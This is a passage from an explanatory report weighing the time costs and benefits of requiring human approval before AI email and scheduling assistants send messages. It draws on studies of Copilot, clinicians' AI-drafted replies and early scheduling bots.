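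Besides acting or doing nothing, the assistant can ask. Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it is usually a little worse than just taking a wanted one. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the person wants the action falls between two thresholds. Doing nothing is best below the lower threshold, and acting is best above the upper one.

In the budget reply example, the assistant has finished the draft, and the alternative is for the manager to write the reply herself. With the same assumed inputs, sending a good draft without asking saves her 4 minutes, and sending a bad one loses her 60. If the assistant asks first, a good draft saves her 3.1 minutes, and a bad one takes 0.6 minutes of reading and clicking, provided she always notices the fault. By the rule, the assistant should ask when the chance that the draft is good is between 16% and 98.5%,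 and send without asking only above 98.5%.

If she notices only half of the bad drafts, asking about a bad one loses 30.6 minutes on average, and the range for asking shrinks to between 91% and 97%. The upper limit corresponds to the 3% threshold from the break-even condition. Below the lower limit, an inattentive manager is better off writing the reply herself, because she would approve too many weak drafts.

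LookOut had an easier job than a modern assistant because it left the user to save the appointment, so a wrong guess only opened an unwanted window and irritated her. When a wrong guess wastes an hour, the thresholds move close to 100%, and an assistant that overrates its drafts by two percentage points will send some that it should have asked about. Good estimates are also hard to get. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that reliable confidence scores for each small piece of text do not automatically give a reliable score for the whole document.

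Researchers still build on the rule. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. But those questions were about what the user wanted. To answer an approval request, she has to look for mistakes, which takes more effort, and she may miss them.

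### Three messages, three hours

None of these formulas includes the time a message spends waiting for approval. Suppose the assistant is arranging a site visit. It asks the engineer for a free day, asks the contractor to confirm it, then tells the client. Each email after the first depends on the reply to the one before, and the manager has to approve all three. She checks her approval requests every two hours.

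If a draft is equally likely to be ready at any point in those two hours, it waits an hour on average, so three drafts wait about three hours in total. The manager spends 0.9 minutes on each, or 2.7 minutes altogether. Waiting therefore adds more than sixty times as much to the elapsed time as her work does, and she doesn't count any of it in her own account of how long the job took.

Three hours may be too low. If the engineer always answers within minutes, each following draft is ready just after the manager has checked and waits nearly the full two hours, which brings the total to about five hours. Irregular checking also lengthens the wait. If she checks at random moments that are two hours apart on average, the average wait is two hours, because a draft is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one. Three unrelated emails that are ready together take less time, because they all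 wait for the same check.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who oversees several agents and is only sometimes available. They assign separate costs to notifying her, to the time she spends answering and to each period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent can do better by asking early if it has other work to do while it waits. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how the tasks delayed one another cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. This gain may not carry over to outgoing mail, because the agents in the model ask for missing information, which they can sometimes find themselves, while an assistant that has finished an email can only wait.

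In *Queue & AI*, a reviewer who spends more time on each draft also lengthens the queue for everything else that needs her attention. The delay would be noticeable for someone who approves replies for a busy shared mailbox, but negligible for a manager with two approvals a day.

### What an interruption costs

Checking for requests more often, or having each one pop up on the screen, cuts the waiting but takes more working time than the six seconds allowed for K.

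Six seconds is reasonable if the manager is already in the chat or between tasks. *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?* (Murty, Dadlani and Das, 2022) reports on the computer use of 137 people in three large companies, recorded for up to five weeks. People needed a little over two seconds to reorient themselves after each switch between applications, and they switched nearly 1,200 times a day, which took up 9% of their working time. Murty founded the company whose software took the measurements, but *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026), a study of 1,017 employees at eight organisations, also puts the total at nearly a tenth of the work year.

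An approval request takes more of a person's time when it interrupts other work. For *The Cost of Email Interruption*, Jackson, Dawson and Wilson recorded the screens of 15 employees at a British office supplier over 28 working days, without telling them when they were being recorded. After an email interruption, employees took an average of 64 seconds to return to their earlier pace, as judged by someone watching the recordings. They reacted to 70% of emails within six seconds of arrival.

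Adding 64 seconds to K cuts the saving on the budget reply from 2.85 minutes to 1.78. The acknowledgement now takes the manager almost a minute longer than writing it herself would. Checking every 15 minutes instead of every two hours would reduce the average wait from an hour to seven and a half minutes, but if every check interrupted something, an eight-hour day would contain 32 interruptions instead of four. At 64 seconds each, recovery would take 34 minutes a day instead of about four.

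Some studies report far longer disruptions. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes away from their suspended work, then took about 16 more minutes to resume it properly. The total of about 26 minutes would be the wrong value for K, because people spent much of that time on other work, including reading and answering mail, some of which they would have had to deal with anyway.

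The same caution applies to the figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds that people often quote as the time needed to regain concentration. In an interview with Gallup, the researcher Gloria Mark gave it as the average time before people resumed interrupted work, among tasks they resumed the same day. They usually did about two other tasks in between.

Mark's later experiment with the 12 emails found no loss of time. When a "supervisor" phoned or messaged participants about every two minutes, they finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes, not counting the interruptions themselves, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions. They made no more errors, but their emails were slightly shorter, and their average stress rose from about 7 to just over 9 on a 20-point scale. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. Most of the participants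 were students, and each session was short, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could keep this up for a week. By contrast, Loughborough University's *The true cost of email interruptions* (2012) describes a small study at a car rental company in which email interruptions made a typical task take a third longer.

No single value of K fits all this evidence, and none of these studies measured approval requests. An approval request may be easier to handle than a new email because the assistant has already written the answer, or harder if the manager has to remember a task she handed over two hours earlier. A fair guess for K is between six seconds and a little over a minute, with the lower end for requests she handles between tasks.

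### What the arithmetic leaves out

The comparison assumes that the manager forgets about a message once the assistant can send it alone, but a nervous manager won't. If she opens her Sent folder to see what went out, she spends R minutes reading, and the saving on the budget reply without the approval step falls from 3.75 minutes to 3.25. By then it is too late to stop the email. Even if she never looks, she may worry, and the formula doesn't count that.

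Reading outgoing mail before it is sent lets a manager catch mistakes, and it also keeps her aware of what she has told people. When a client phones about the budget, the manager who approved the reply knows which figures the client has. If the assistant sent it alone, she has to look up what it promised in her name while the client waits. This matters more with a client on a project that runs for months than with a supplier she will never write to again.

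Counting only minutes also leaves out stress. Czerwinski, Johns and Iqbal (2016), in *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace*, followed 40 information workers for two weeks and found that those who spent more time on email felt less productive and more stressed. An assistant that cuts this time might therefore also reduce stress. But busy, stressful work may itself produce more email, and workers who approve drafts are still spending time on email.

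Finally, the inputs change with use. The manager learns which instructions work, so q falls. She may also learn less about writing difficult emails, which would raise C when the assistant is unavailable. R is likely to fall too, because she either gets quicker at spotting what matters or stops reading. Both would lower the calculated cost of the approval step, so someone would also have to measure d to tell them apart.

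## How much time does drafting save when a person still has to send?

In a large experiment at 66 firms, office workers who regularly used an AI assistant spent about three and a half hours less on email each week. Studies at two Californian health systems detected no time savings for clinicians who received drafts of their replies to patients. A person sent every message in both settings, so any savings are net of the time spent on approval.

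The two results probably differ because the office assistant also summarised threads and answered questions about old mail, while the clinicians' tool only wrote replies. Drafting alone seems to save little time on most messages, although many people find working from a draft less tiring.

### Email at 66 firms

The best evidence on ordinary office mail comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers, mostly analysts, project managers and similar staff. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot for about six months. In Outlook, Copilot could summarise email chains, flag messages that needed an answer, answer questions about the mailbox and write drafts, but it could not send them. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft,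 but they measured time from activity logs rather than relying on opinions of the product.

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers with a Copilot licence cut this by 1.3 hours, or about 11%, compared with colleagues without one. The 1.3-hour average includes licence holders who rarely used Copilot and the tenth who never opened it.

The larger and more often quoted figure, 3.6 hours or 31%, is an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. It attributes the whole difference between the two groups to these regular users, so it is too high if lighter users also saved time. An employer considering licences for everyone should probably plan on closer to 1.3 hours, though that also depends on the firm. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted Copilot use far better than industry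 or the worker's own earlier habits did.

Workers with Copilot answered about as many conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, so they did not save time by leaving mail unanswered. The researchers could not see the text, so they could not tell from the logs whether the answers got better or worse.

Drafting probably accounts for only part of the saving. Saving 3.6 hours over 14 conversations means saving about 15 minutes on each, yet the project manager's whole budget reply was assumed to take four minutes by hand. Some conversations need several replies, and the count leaves out messages that a worker starts herself, but typing less is still unlikely to save 3.6 hours. Regular users also opened about 21 fewer emails a week, out of about 158, which Dillon and colleagues find unsurprising if people were reading thread summaries instead.

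The way the researchers measured email time also matters. They counted a worker as being in an email session as long as she opened a message at least every 15 minutes. Someone who spends the morning writing a report but opens a message every ten minutes is therefore recorded as doing email all morning. If Copilot led her to check less often, her recorded email time would fall steeply even if she spent almost as many minutes reading and writing email.

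Regular users gathered their email into fewer sessions and gained nearly four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without Outlook. They also spent about 50 minutes less on email outside their usual hours. Longer stretches without interruption are valuable in themselves, but they are not the same as 3.6 hours less work.

### Diaries, surveys and a stopwatch

British civil servants tested the same product in late 2024, and their employers measured the time saved mostly by asking them. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Twelve public bodies took part, sharing 20,000 licences. Towards the end of the three-month trial, 7,115 users chose a band for their daily saving in a survey, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The service took the midpoint of each band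 and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

The survey had no comparison group, and keen users were probably more likely to answer it. Only 2% of respondents said they had not used Copilot, but the logs show that about a fifth of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. Still, 26 minutes is plausible. Dillon and colleagues' 1.3 hours a week works out at 15 minutes a day on email alone, averaged over everyone with a licence.

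The civil servants estimated the effect of everything Copilot did for them, and email was a minor part of it. They estimated that it saved 24 minutes on drafting documents but only nine on communication tasks, such as scheduling meetings, though they did communication tasks much more often.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, studied its own staff more closely and was less impressed. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and guessing how long it would have taken without. The analysts counted the time as a loss when a person had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot, a step that surveys of this kind usually omit.

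By this method, AI drafting saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) on an email and 1.3 hours on a written report or briefing. The adjustment left the email figure unchanged but reduced the saving from summarising emails from 0.6 hours to 0.2. A likely reason is that people who draft an email usually have to send one anyway, while summaries are so easy to request that people ask for them on threads they would otherwise have skimmed or ignored.

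Scheduling tasks had the worst result, each taking 0.6 hours longer with Copilot after the adjustment. This contradicts the cross-government survey, but only 14 diary entries concerned scheduling.

The department found a much smaller saving than twelve minutes per email when it timed people directly. Its researchers watched six people with Copilot and five without as they worked through short tasks. Those with Copilot were 13 seconds faster on the email task, averaging 7 minutes 30 seconds against 7 minutes 43 seconds. Eleven people are far too few to settle the question. But the diary estimate is also uncertain, because the diary asked for times in hours, an awkward unit for an email, and people may have recorded the difficult messages and forgotten the easy ones.

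The emails written with Copilot were better, if the test is reliable enough to show that. An analyst who did not know which emails had been written with Copilot gave those emails 4.7 out of 5 for quality, against 3.5 for the others. They also scored higher on accuracy, but by a smaller margin. A manager might well value a better email written in the same time, but a study that measures only time would show no benefit.

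In the diaries, people also reported that quality assurance took less time than it would have without Copilot for about half of the emails. The text may have been cleaner, or they may have read it less carefully because they hadn't written it themselves, and either would count as time saved.

The department found no robust evidence that any of this led to higher productivity, though it admits it collected little data on the question. Colleagues without a licence noticed no improvement in those who had one. Some participants said they used the time for more strategic work, and others for training or a walk at lunchtime.

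### Support staff with suggested replies

A customer support tool is a better test of drafting than a general office tool, because answering people is the employee's main job. In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined an AI assistant that suggested replies, which support staff could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who did not yet have it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access to the assistant increased the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%. This measured gain is equivalent to about 12% less time per issue. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), the 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 support staff and also found happier customers and lower staff turnover.

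So an approval step need not cancel out the benefit of a draft, but an office may not see the full 14% gain. Highly skilled staff gained less, and an analysis of the conversations suggested that the assistant led weaker staff to write more like the best ones. Some of the gain therefore came from giving staff know-how they lacked, and a project manager who has dealt with a client for a year lacks little of it.

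Approving a draft is also different in customer support than in an ordinary office. A support worker already has the conversation open when the suggestion appears, so she doesn't have to change windows or recall what the customer wanted, and she sees the suggestion immediately rather than two hours later. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary office is a shared mailbox for routine enquiries with someone on duty.

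Of the support staff surveyed at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, 77% also agreed or strongly agreed that suggestions made them faster, but only 64% agreed that the quality of the suggestions was good (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). Some of them evidently found a mediocre suggestion quicker to use than none. These are opinions, though, and clinicians' experience shows that opinions about time need checking against logs.

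### Clinicians' inboxes

Patients in many health systems can write to their doctor through an online portal, and the volume of messages has become a leading cause of clinician burnout. Since 2023, several American hospitals have used a tool that drafts a reply before the clinician opens the message. She sees the message and the draft together and can start with the draft or a blank reply. Either way, she has to finish the text and send it herself.

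This is almost purely draft-only access. The drafts arrive without a request, so the clinician spends no time writing instructions. At the University of California San Diego, a draft took about 55 seconds to appear, and if it wasn't ready within four minutes, the physician saw the message without it.

Discussion of this question starts from two studies of pilot programs in the summer of 2023. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared 162 Stanford clinicians in the five weeks after the tool arrived with a five-week period before it, without a control group. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, used a stronger design. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians in San Diego to receive drafts immediately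 or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had not joined. Both teams measured time using the record system's logs.

| | Stanford | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts used, where one was available | 20%, averaged over clinicians | Not among the main outcomes |
| Reading time per message | 6.7 seconds longer, within chance | 21.8% longer |
| Time to write the reply | 5.1 seconds longer, within chance | 5.9% shorter, within chance |
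| Length of reply | Not among the outcomes | 17.9% longer |
| Reported task load (0 to 100) | Down from 61 to 47 | Not among the main outcomes |
| Reported work exhaustion (0 to 4) | Down from 1.95 to 1.62 | Not among the main outcomes |

The Stanford clinicians used so few drafts that their average reply time could hardly have changed. During the pilot, each clinician sent about 79 replies and started fewer than nine of them, or about one in nine, from a draft. If each draft had saved a full minute, the average reply time would have dropped by only about six and a half seconds, from roughly 260. Individual clinicians' averages varied too much between periods for anyone to detect such a small change. The result makes a large saving across the whole inbox unlikely, but clinicians may or may not have saved time on the particular replies they started from a draft.

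The San Diego results are less clear than the percentages suggest. In the group that received drafts at once, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31, while median reply time fell from 70 seconds to 60, then rose to 65. Physicians therefore spent about five more seconds reading and five to ten fewer writing. But the delayed group's reading time also rose, from 25 seconds to 29, before it had received any drafts, and its median reply time rose from 64 seconds to 71 after it received them. Some of the extra reading may therefore have another cause, and the apparent saving in writing time is uncertain because the delayed group didn't show it.

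The study was also designed to detect a 20% cut in time. Its margin of error for writing time runs from 16.6% shorter to 6.2% longer, so a 10% saving would fit the data quite well.

In one example from San Diego, a patient had written to a physician about knee and elbow pain. The 103-word AI draft included a sentence welcoming the knee's improvement and mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept the sentence about the knee but replaced the rest, explaining that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that she would rather examine the elbow first. Her reply was 59 words long. Another physician kept the draft's good wishes for a holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand but rewrote the passage about a drug's dose, which made the reply slightly longer than the draft. Both physicians used the AI's pleasantries but still had to work out the medical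 advice themselves.

At Stanford, clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, physicians and other senior practitioners there used 15%, and nurses used 11%. The pharmacists were also the most enthusiastic about recommending the tool, yet they took 54 seconds longer per reply than before, mostly in reading. There were only eight of them, so the slowdown could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of speed.

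### More drafts used, but no less time

A later study in the Netherlands tests whether low use explains the lack of time savings. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, report that staff at the university hospital in Groningen used a draft as a template in 58% of cases, almost three times Stanford's rate. Staff wrote faster but took longer to start acting on a message, and their total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

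Wider reviews describe the same pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or anonymised messages, which can show whether a draft is good but not whether it saves time. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Logged time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

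Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current models are much stronger and should produce more drafts that a clinician can send with few changes. The Groningen result suggests that this will save less time than one might hope, because better drafts reduce writing time but much of the work is reading. To show that newer models save more time, a study would need logs of the whole time from opening a message to sending the reply.

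### Why it feels easier when the clock does not move

A draft replaces some typing with reading, and the sender has to read it even if she doesn't use it. Suppose that every message takes five seconds longer to read, as the San Diego medians suggest, and that a clinician uses one draft in five, as at Stanford. Each draft she uses must then save her more than 25 seconds of writing for her to gain any time. That is over a third of the 70 seconds that a reply typically took in San Diego before the drafts arrived. At the Groningen rate of use, each draft used would have to save only nine seconds to make up for the extra reading.

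Unsuitable drafts are common enough to reduce the time saved. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists a simulated test with eye specialists in which 54% to 90% of GPT-4's answers to patients' messages were appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. When a draft is inappropriate, the specialist has to read it, reject it and write her own reply, which takes longer than writing one without a draft.

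Longer replies also use up time. San Diego physicians wrote replies 18% longer in about the same time, so in a narrow sense they became more productive. Whether patients benefited from the extra text is unclear. Some physicians valued the kinder tone, while others found it "overly nice". In office mail, the client also has to read the extra text, and no study of the sender's time measures the client's reading time.

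None of this explains the relief that clinicians report, part of which may be real. The Stanford questionnaire measured how demanding the work felt, not how long it took. Correcting a text can be less tiring than writing one from scratch, especially at the end of a clinic. One San Diego physician liked the drafts' empathic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it".

The evidence for relief is weaker than the evidence from the logs, however. Only 73 of the 162 Stanford clinicians completed both questionnaires, there was no control group, and five weeks is short enough that novelty may have influenced their answers. Before trying the tool, they expected it to save them time, and afterwards they agreed to almost the same extent that it had, although the logs showed no saving. Their answers seem to reflect how they felt about the tool more than how long they spent using it. The civil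 servants' reported saving of 26 minutes a day may be unreliable for the same reason.

Drafting could save office workers more or less time than it saves clinicians. A wrong answer to a patient can injure someone, so clinicians presumably read drafts more carefully than a manager reads a note about a meeting, and lose more of the saving. But Stanford excluded messages with attachments, which are common in business mail, as well as messages in other languages and messages sent on a patient's behalf. Technical limits left another 5% without a draft.

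The time saved also depends on what the assistant can look up. Stanford's tool worked from the patient's message, a few items such as allergies, and the last clinic note. The project manager's assistant can find the revised spreadsheet and the client's request for figures without tax. Finding these herself might have taken her longer than writing the reply, so if the assistant saves her five minutes, most of that saving comes from the search.

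### Savings that never reach the approval step

Much of what office assistants do doesn't involve sending anything. They find files, summarise reports and threads, take notes in meetings and sort the inbox. A firm can still use them for all of this if it permanently limits them to draft-only access.

In the department's timed tasks, staff with Copilot took an average of 12 minutes 37 seconds to summarise reports, while those without it took 41 minutes 34 seconds. The Copilot group's summaries also scored higher for accuracy. The saving was 29 minutes, compared with 13 seconds for the email task. With so few people the exact numbers mean little, but chance is a less convincing explanation for a gap of half an hour than for one of 13 seconds. In the diaries, Copilot saved 0.7 hours per task on both searching for information and summarising a meeting, more than three times the saving on writing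 an email. The Government Digital Service also reports that over 70% of its respondents spent less time on searching and mundane tasks.

People can also use an assistant without saving time. Workers in Dillon and colleagues' experiment were more likely to use Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat, than in any other application, largely for notes and summaries. But they spent as long in meetings as before, perhaps because one person with an assistant cannot shorten a meeting for everyone else. They may still have listened less anxiously or remembered more.

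The results were more hopeful for shared documents, where the saving was in elapsed time. A document with several contributors took about 12 days from its first edit until it was nearly finished, and about three days less when the main author used Copilot regularly. Documents with a single author were not finished any sooner. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have felt more comfortable using Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits than to write text. The contributors could already open the file, so nobody had to approve new access. The estimate is rough because it draws on less than a third of the workers in the experiment.

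Figures for the total time that AI saves are therefore a poor measure of how much time the approval step takes. A manufacturer who says that requiring approval puts savings of 26 minutes a day at risk is including time saved on meeting notes, searches and briefings, most of which need no approval.

### What no study has compared

All of these studies compare people who have an AI assistant with people who do not, or with the same people at an earlier date. None includes a group whose assistant sent messages without approval. The studies therefore measure the time saved with the approval step in place, and estimating how much time that step takes requires other evidence.

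Pressing Send adds almost no time in these settings, because office workers and clinicians already had to do it before they had an assistant. Reading and correcting the drafts takes longer. At the 0.9 minutes assumed for the project manager's budget reply, this would take about 13 minutes a week for 14 answered conversations. That is small compared with the 77 minutes a week that the average worker with a Copilot licence saved, but it would be larger for someone who sends fifty short messages a day.

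Automatic sending could save clinicians at most the whole time they now spend on a message, which is about a minute and a half going by the San Diego medians. A third of that is spent reading, including the patient's own message. A doctor who skipped the reading would save half a minute but might miss a symptom that should have led to an appointment. A manager who stops reading her clients' emails runs a similar but milder risk.

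The studies provide the least evidence about how long people wait for a reply. Before the experiment, workers in Dillon and colleagues' study took an average of 16.4 hours to answer emails that they answered within a week. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, reports that workers with Copilot replied somewhat faster. In the later analysis, regular users answered less than half an hour sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. So the assistant could have a draft ready in about a minute, but the client still waited most of a day for a reply. The logs do not show how much of that time a finished draft would have spent waiting to be sent, or how much the sender needed to decide what to say.

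## Which gains are lost when nothing goes out without a click?

The approval step is a small burden when a person at her desk wants one reply, but a larger one when a job needs several messages or runs while she is away. The project manager can approve her budget reply in under a minute, but if she asks the assistant to find a time that suits two busy people, she has to come back to approve every message.

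Besides working time and elapsed time, she can therefore lose the ability to delegate, which means handing over a job and not being needed again until it is finished. This may happen even when the clicks take only seconds.

### Work done overnight or during meetings

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to compare three contractors' bids and draft an email to the client about them, then leaves at six. The comparison needs no approval, so it is ready long before she returns. She reads the email at half past eight the next morning and sends it. The client was at home for most of the wait, so the approval step delayed him by half an hour at most.

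According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished software changes ready for review by morning. An automated check replaces the approval requests during the night, but a person still reviews the changes.

A delay matters only if the recipient would have used the time. An email that waits three hours while the manager is in meetings can therefore hold up more work than one that waits all night, because the people waiting for it are at work. An overnight delay can matter when the recipient is in another time zone. If the client's office is nine hours ahead, an email that the manager approves at 9:00 arrives there at 18:00, and the client probably answers it the next day. If the assistant had sent it without approval, it could have been in the client's inbox when he started work.

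Even without an approval click, a job may not be finished by morning. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a task in a remote browser can continue after the user closes her laptop, but it stops if a website asks her to sign in. Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session.

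### Scheduling assistants before ChatGPT

Email assistants were arranging meetings without approval for each message years before current language models. Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues (2017) tested the best documented one, Microsoft's Calendar.help, in several trials during 2015 and 2016.

A user copied the assistant, "Cal", into an email to the person she wanted to meet. Cal checked her calendar, offered the other person some free times and negotiated if none suited. It sent a reminder if the person didn't answer. Once they had agreed on a time, it put the meeting in her calendar and sent the invitation. She did not have to approve any of these messages.

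People did most of Cal's work. The system divided each request into small steps, such as finding a meeting's length in an email, and gave the steps it could not automate to paid workers. If a request didn't fit the usual pattern, an expert took it over. Experts had to step in on 61% of requests, often because someone sent an unexpected answer, rejected all the times or did not reply.

In the last trial, 178 people made 1,894 requests and Cal arranged 1,626 meetings. It sent and received 15,659 emails, about eight per request. If half of them were outgoing, a user who had to approve each one would have clicked about four times per request.

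One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes on each meeting, and "probably" two to three hours a week. The second figure looks far too high for most people. The average user arranged 2.1 meetings a week, which at that rate would save six to eleven minutes. Even the heaviest user, with 13 a week, would have saved only about an hour. Without a comparison group, the estimate of three to five minutes is only an impression.

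Users also valued Cal for keeping track of who had answered and chasing those who had not, a benefit these minutes don't include. Some users called this work the biggest burden of scheduling.

The labour had mostly moved to someone else. Requests that needed an expert took an average of 19.3 minutes of paid work, and the rest took 2.6 minutes. Across all requests, the work averaged nearly 13 minutes, several times what the user thought she saved. A language model could now do much of this work cheaply, so the cost has changed more than the benefit to the user.

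Sending without approval also caused some embarrassment. A job candidate complained that Cal was too pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over. People tended not to use Cal for meetings with more senior people, a choice a user can make in advance without reading every message.

A start-up called x.ai, unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI, sold a similar service. Once a user copied its assistant, Amy Ingram, into an email, it took over the scheduling, and the next thing the user received was a calendar invitation, according to Business Insider. Bizzabo, an event software company, bought x.ai in May 2021 and closed the scheduling tool that October. In the closing notice, *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021), the founder called it a healthy business, so the closure is weak evidence that people did not want to delegate scheduling.

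### How current assistants schedule

For a meeting inside one firm, the approval step adds almost no work. One click is enough because nobody has to negotiate, and the organiser would have pressed Send anyway. Android Authority's *Gemini in Google Calendar is getting so good at scheduling meetings* (2026) reports that Google Calendar can suggest times that suit everyone if the organiser can see their calendars, and that she can move the meeting with one click if several people decline. GadgetBond's *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini* (2026) describes a similar button in Google's workplace chat. Microsoft's Copilot works the same way in both email and chat. In Microsoft's *Outlook* (2025), it turns an email thread into an invitation for the user to review and send, and in Microsoft's *Schedule meetings directly in Copilot Chat*, it also finds times and books rooms.

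People outside the firm usually keep their calendars private, so someone has to ask them when they are free. In a simple case, Gmail can arrange the meeting with one approval. Phonandroid's *Gmail peut désormais organiser vos réunions de groupe tout seul* explains that the user sends a list of possible times, and once the recipients have chosen, Google Calendar automatically invites everyone, including outside guests. If none of the times suits, the user has to propose new ones.

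Gemini Spark can handle a longer exchange, but Google designed it to ask before it sends an email or adds an event. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. A manager on one of those plans who starts a new conversation after the change may therefore not be asked to approve an ordinary scheduling email, unless her organisation requires approval.

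A few products go as far as Cal did. BetaNews' *Google-backed Meet-Ting wants AI to fully manage your calendar* describes an agent that negotiates by email and text message and learns from the user's habits which meetings matter to her. Some people in its six-month trial reportedly used it to book up to 20 meetings a month, including job interviews and investor meetings. The company supplied these figures and has good reason to choose its keenest users.

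Microsoft has also removed the click from replying to meeting invitations. In a spring notice, Microsoft (2026) said that Copilot could accept, follow or decline invitations under rules that the user writes in ordinary language. This standing permission suits an office where most invitations are internal. It would be riskier for a manager whose clients also send her invitations, since a client may see a declined meeting as a snub.

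Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, reports that Google is testing an agent with selected business customers that can have its own name and email address, as Cal did. A time proposed from an assistant's address commits the manager less than one proposed from her own, which weakens one reason for approving every message. Recipients might not notice the difference, though. Many people who wrote to Cal thought it was a real person.

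### One meeting, three people

Suppose the manager wants an hour-long meeting this week with her client and a structural engineer from another firm. The assistant can see only her calendar. It proposes three times, but the engineer can't make any of them and offers two others. The assistant then asks the client about those and, when he accepts one, sends the invitation.

In the table, the client and the engineer always take an hour to answer. When the manager has to approve each message, she approves the first immediately and then checks for requests at 11:00 and 13:00.

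| Step | No approval of each message | Approval of each message |
|---|---|---|
| Manager asks for the meeting | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Proposed times go out | 9:01 | 9:01 |
| Client and engineer have both answered | 10:01 | 10:01 |
| New times go to the client | 10:02 | 11:00 |
| Client accepts one | 11:02 | 12:00 |
| Invitation goes out | 11:03 | 13:00 |

The meeting takes four hours to arrange instead of two, and she can't forget about the job in the meantime. But she loses little working time, because her three approvals take less than a minute in total if each takes the 17 seconds assumed earlier for a short acknowledgement.

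The manager could have each approval request pop up on her screen. That would remove nearly all the waiting, but two of the three approvals would interrupt other work. If each interruption adds the 64 seconds that Jackson, Dawson and Wilson measured for email, the approvals would take three minutes in total, which is the low end of the time the Calendar.help user thought the tool saved per meeting. She would therefore have to choose between keeping most of the speed and keeping most of the saved working time.

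The delay also depends on when she starts. If she asks at 14:00 and checks for the last time at 16:00, the client's acceptance arrives after that and the invitation waits until the next morning. Without approvals, it would have gone out just after 16:00. Unlike most drafts, the invitation loses value while it waits, because by morning the engineer may have given the hour to someone else, and the assistant would then have to start again.

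However, approval slows scheduling most when everyone else replies quickly, and an hour is a quick reply. Workers in Dillon and colleagues' experiment took an average of 16.4 hours to answer an email. At that speed, two rounds would take about 33 hours, and two more hours of waiting for approvals would hardly matter.

### Short replies and reminders

Approving a short message, such as an acknowledgement, takes most of the few seconds that an assistant could save on it. The lost time adds up mainly for people who look after a busy shared mailbox.

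Reminders are short, but people often don't send them because they forget or feel awkward. An assistant that drafts reminders but can't send them solves the problem of forgetting, because the approval request reminds a manager that a client hasn't answered, though she can still put off approving it. Cranshaw and colleagues estimated that an automated reminder brought in 15% to 22% more answers, and they expected a second one to add another 5% to 7%. It is unknown how many of those reminders a busy user would have approved in time.

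In customer service, automatic replies can answer a message without any work from an employee or any wait for the customer. Air Canada's chatbot replied this way, so no employee read its wrong answer about bereavement fares before Jake Moffatt did, and it could have given other customers the same answer.

If an employee had to approve each answer, the chatbot would become much like the suggested replies that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. Staff would work somewhat faster, but the firm would still need someone on duty for every conversation. It would lose most of the benefits of automatic replies, including answers at midnight. It could keep some of them by letting the chatbot reply without approval only to questions with a fixed answer, such as the firm's opening hours.

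Some users do not want this gain. When Claude began sending email from Gmail, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected reactions on X. One person worried that Claude might reveal costs to a client, or another client's confidential work. Someone with that worry would read every message anyway, so an approval step adds no work for them.

### Recurring jobs and jobs that start with an email

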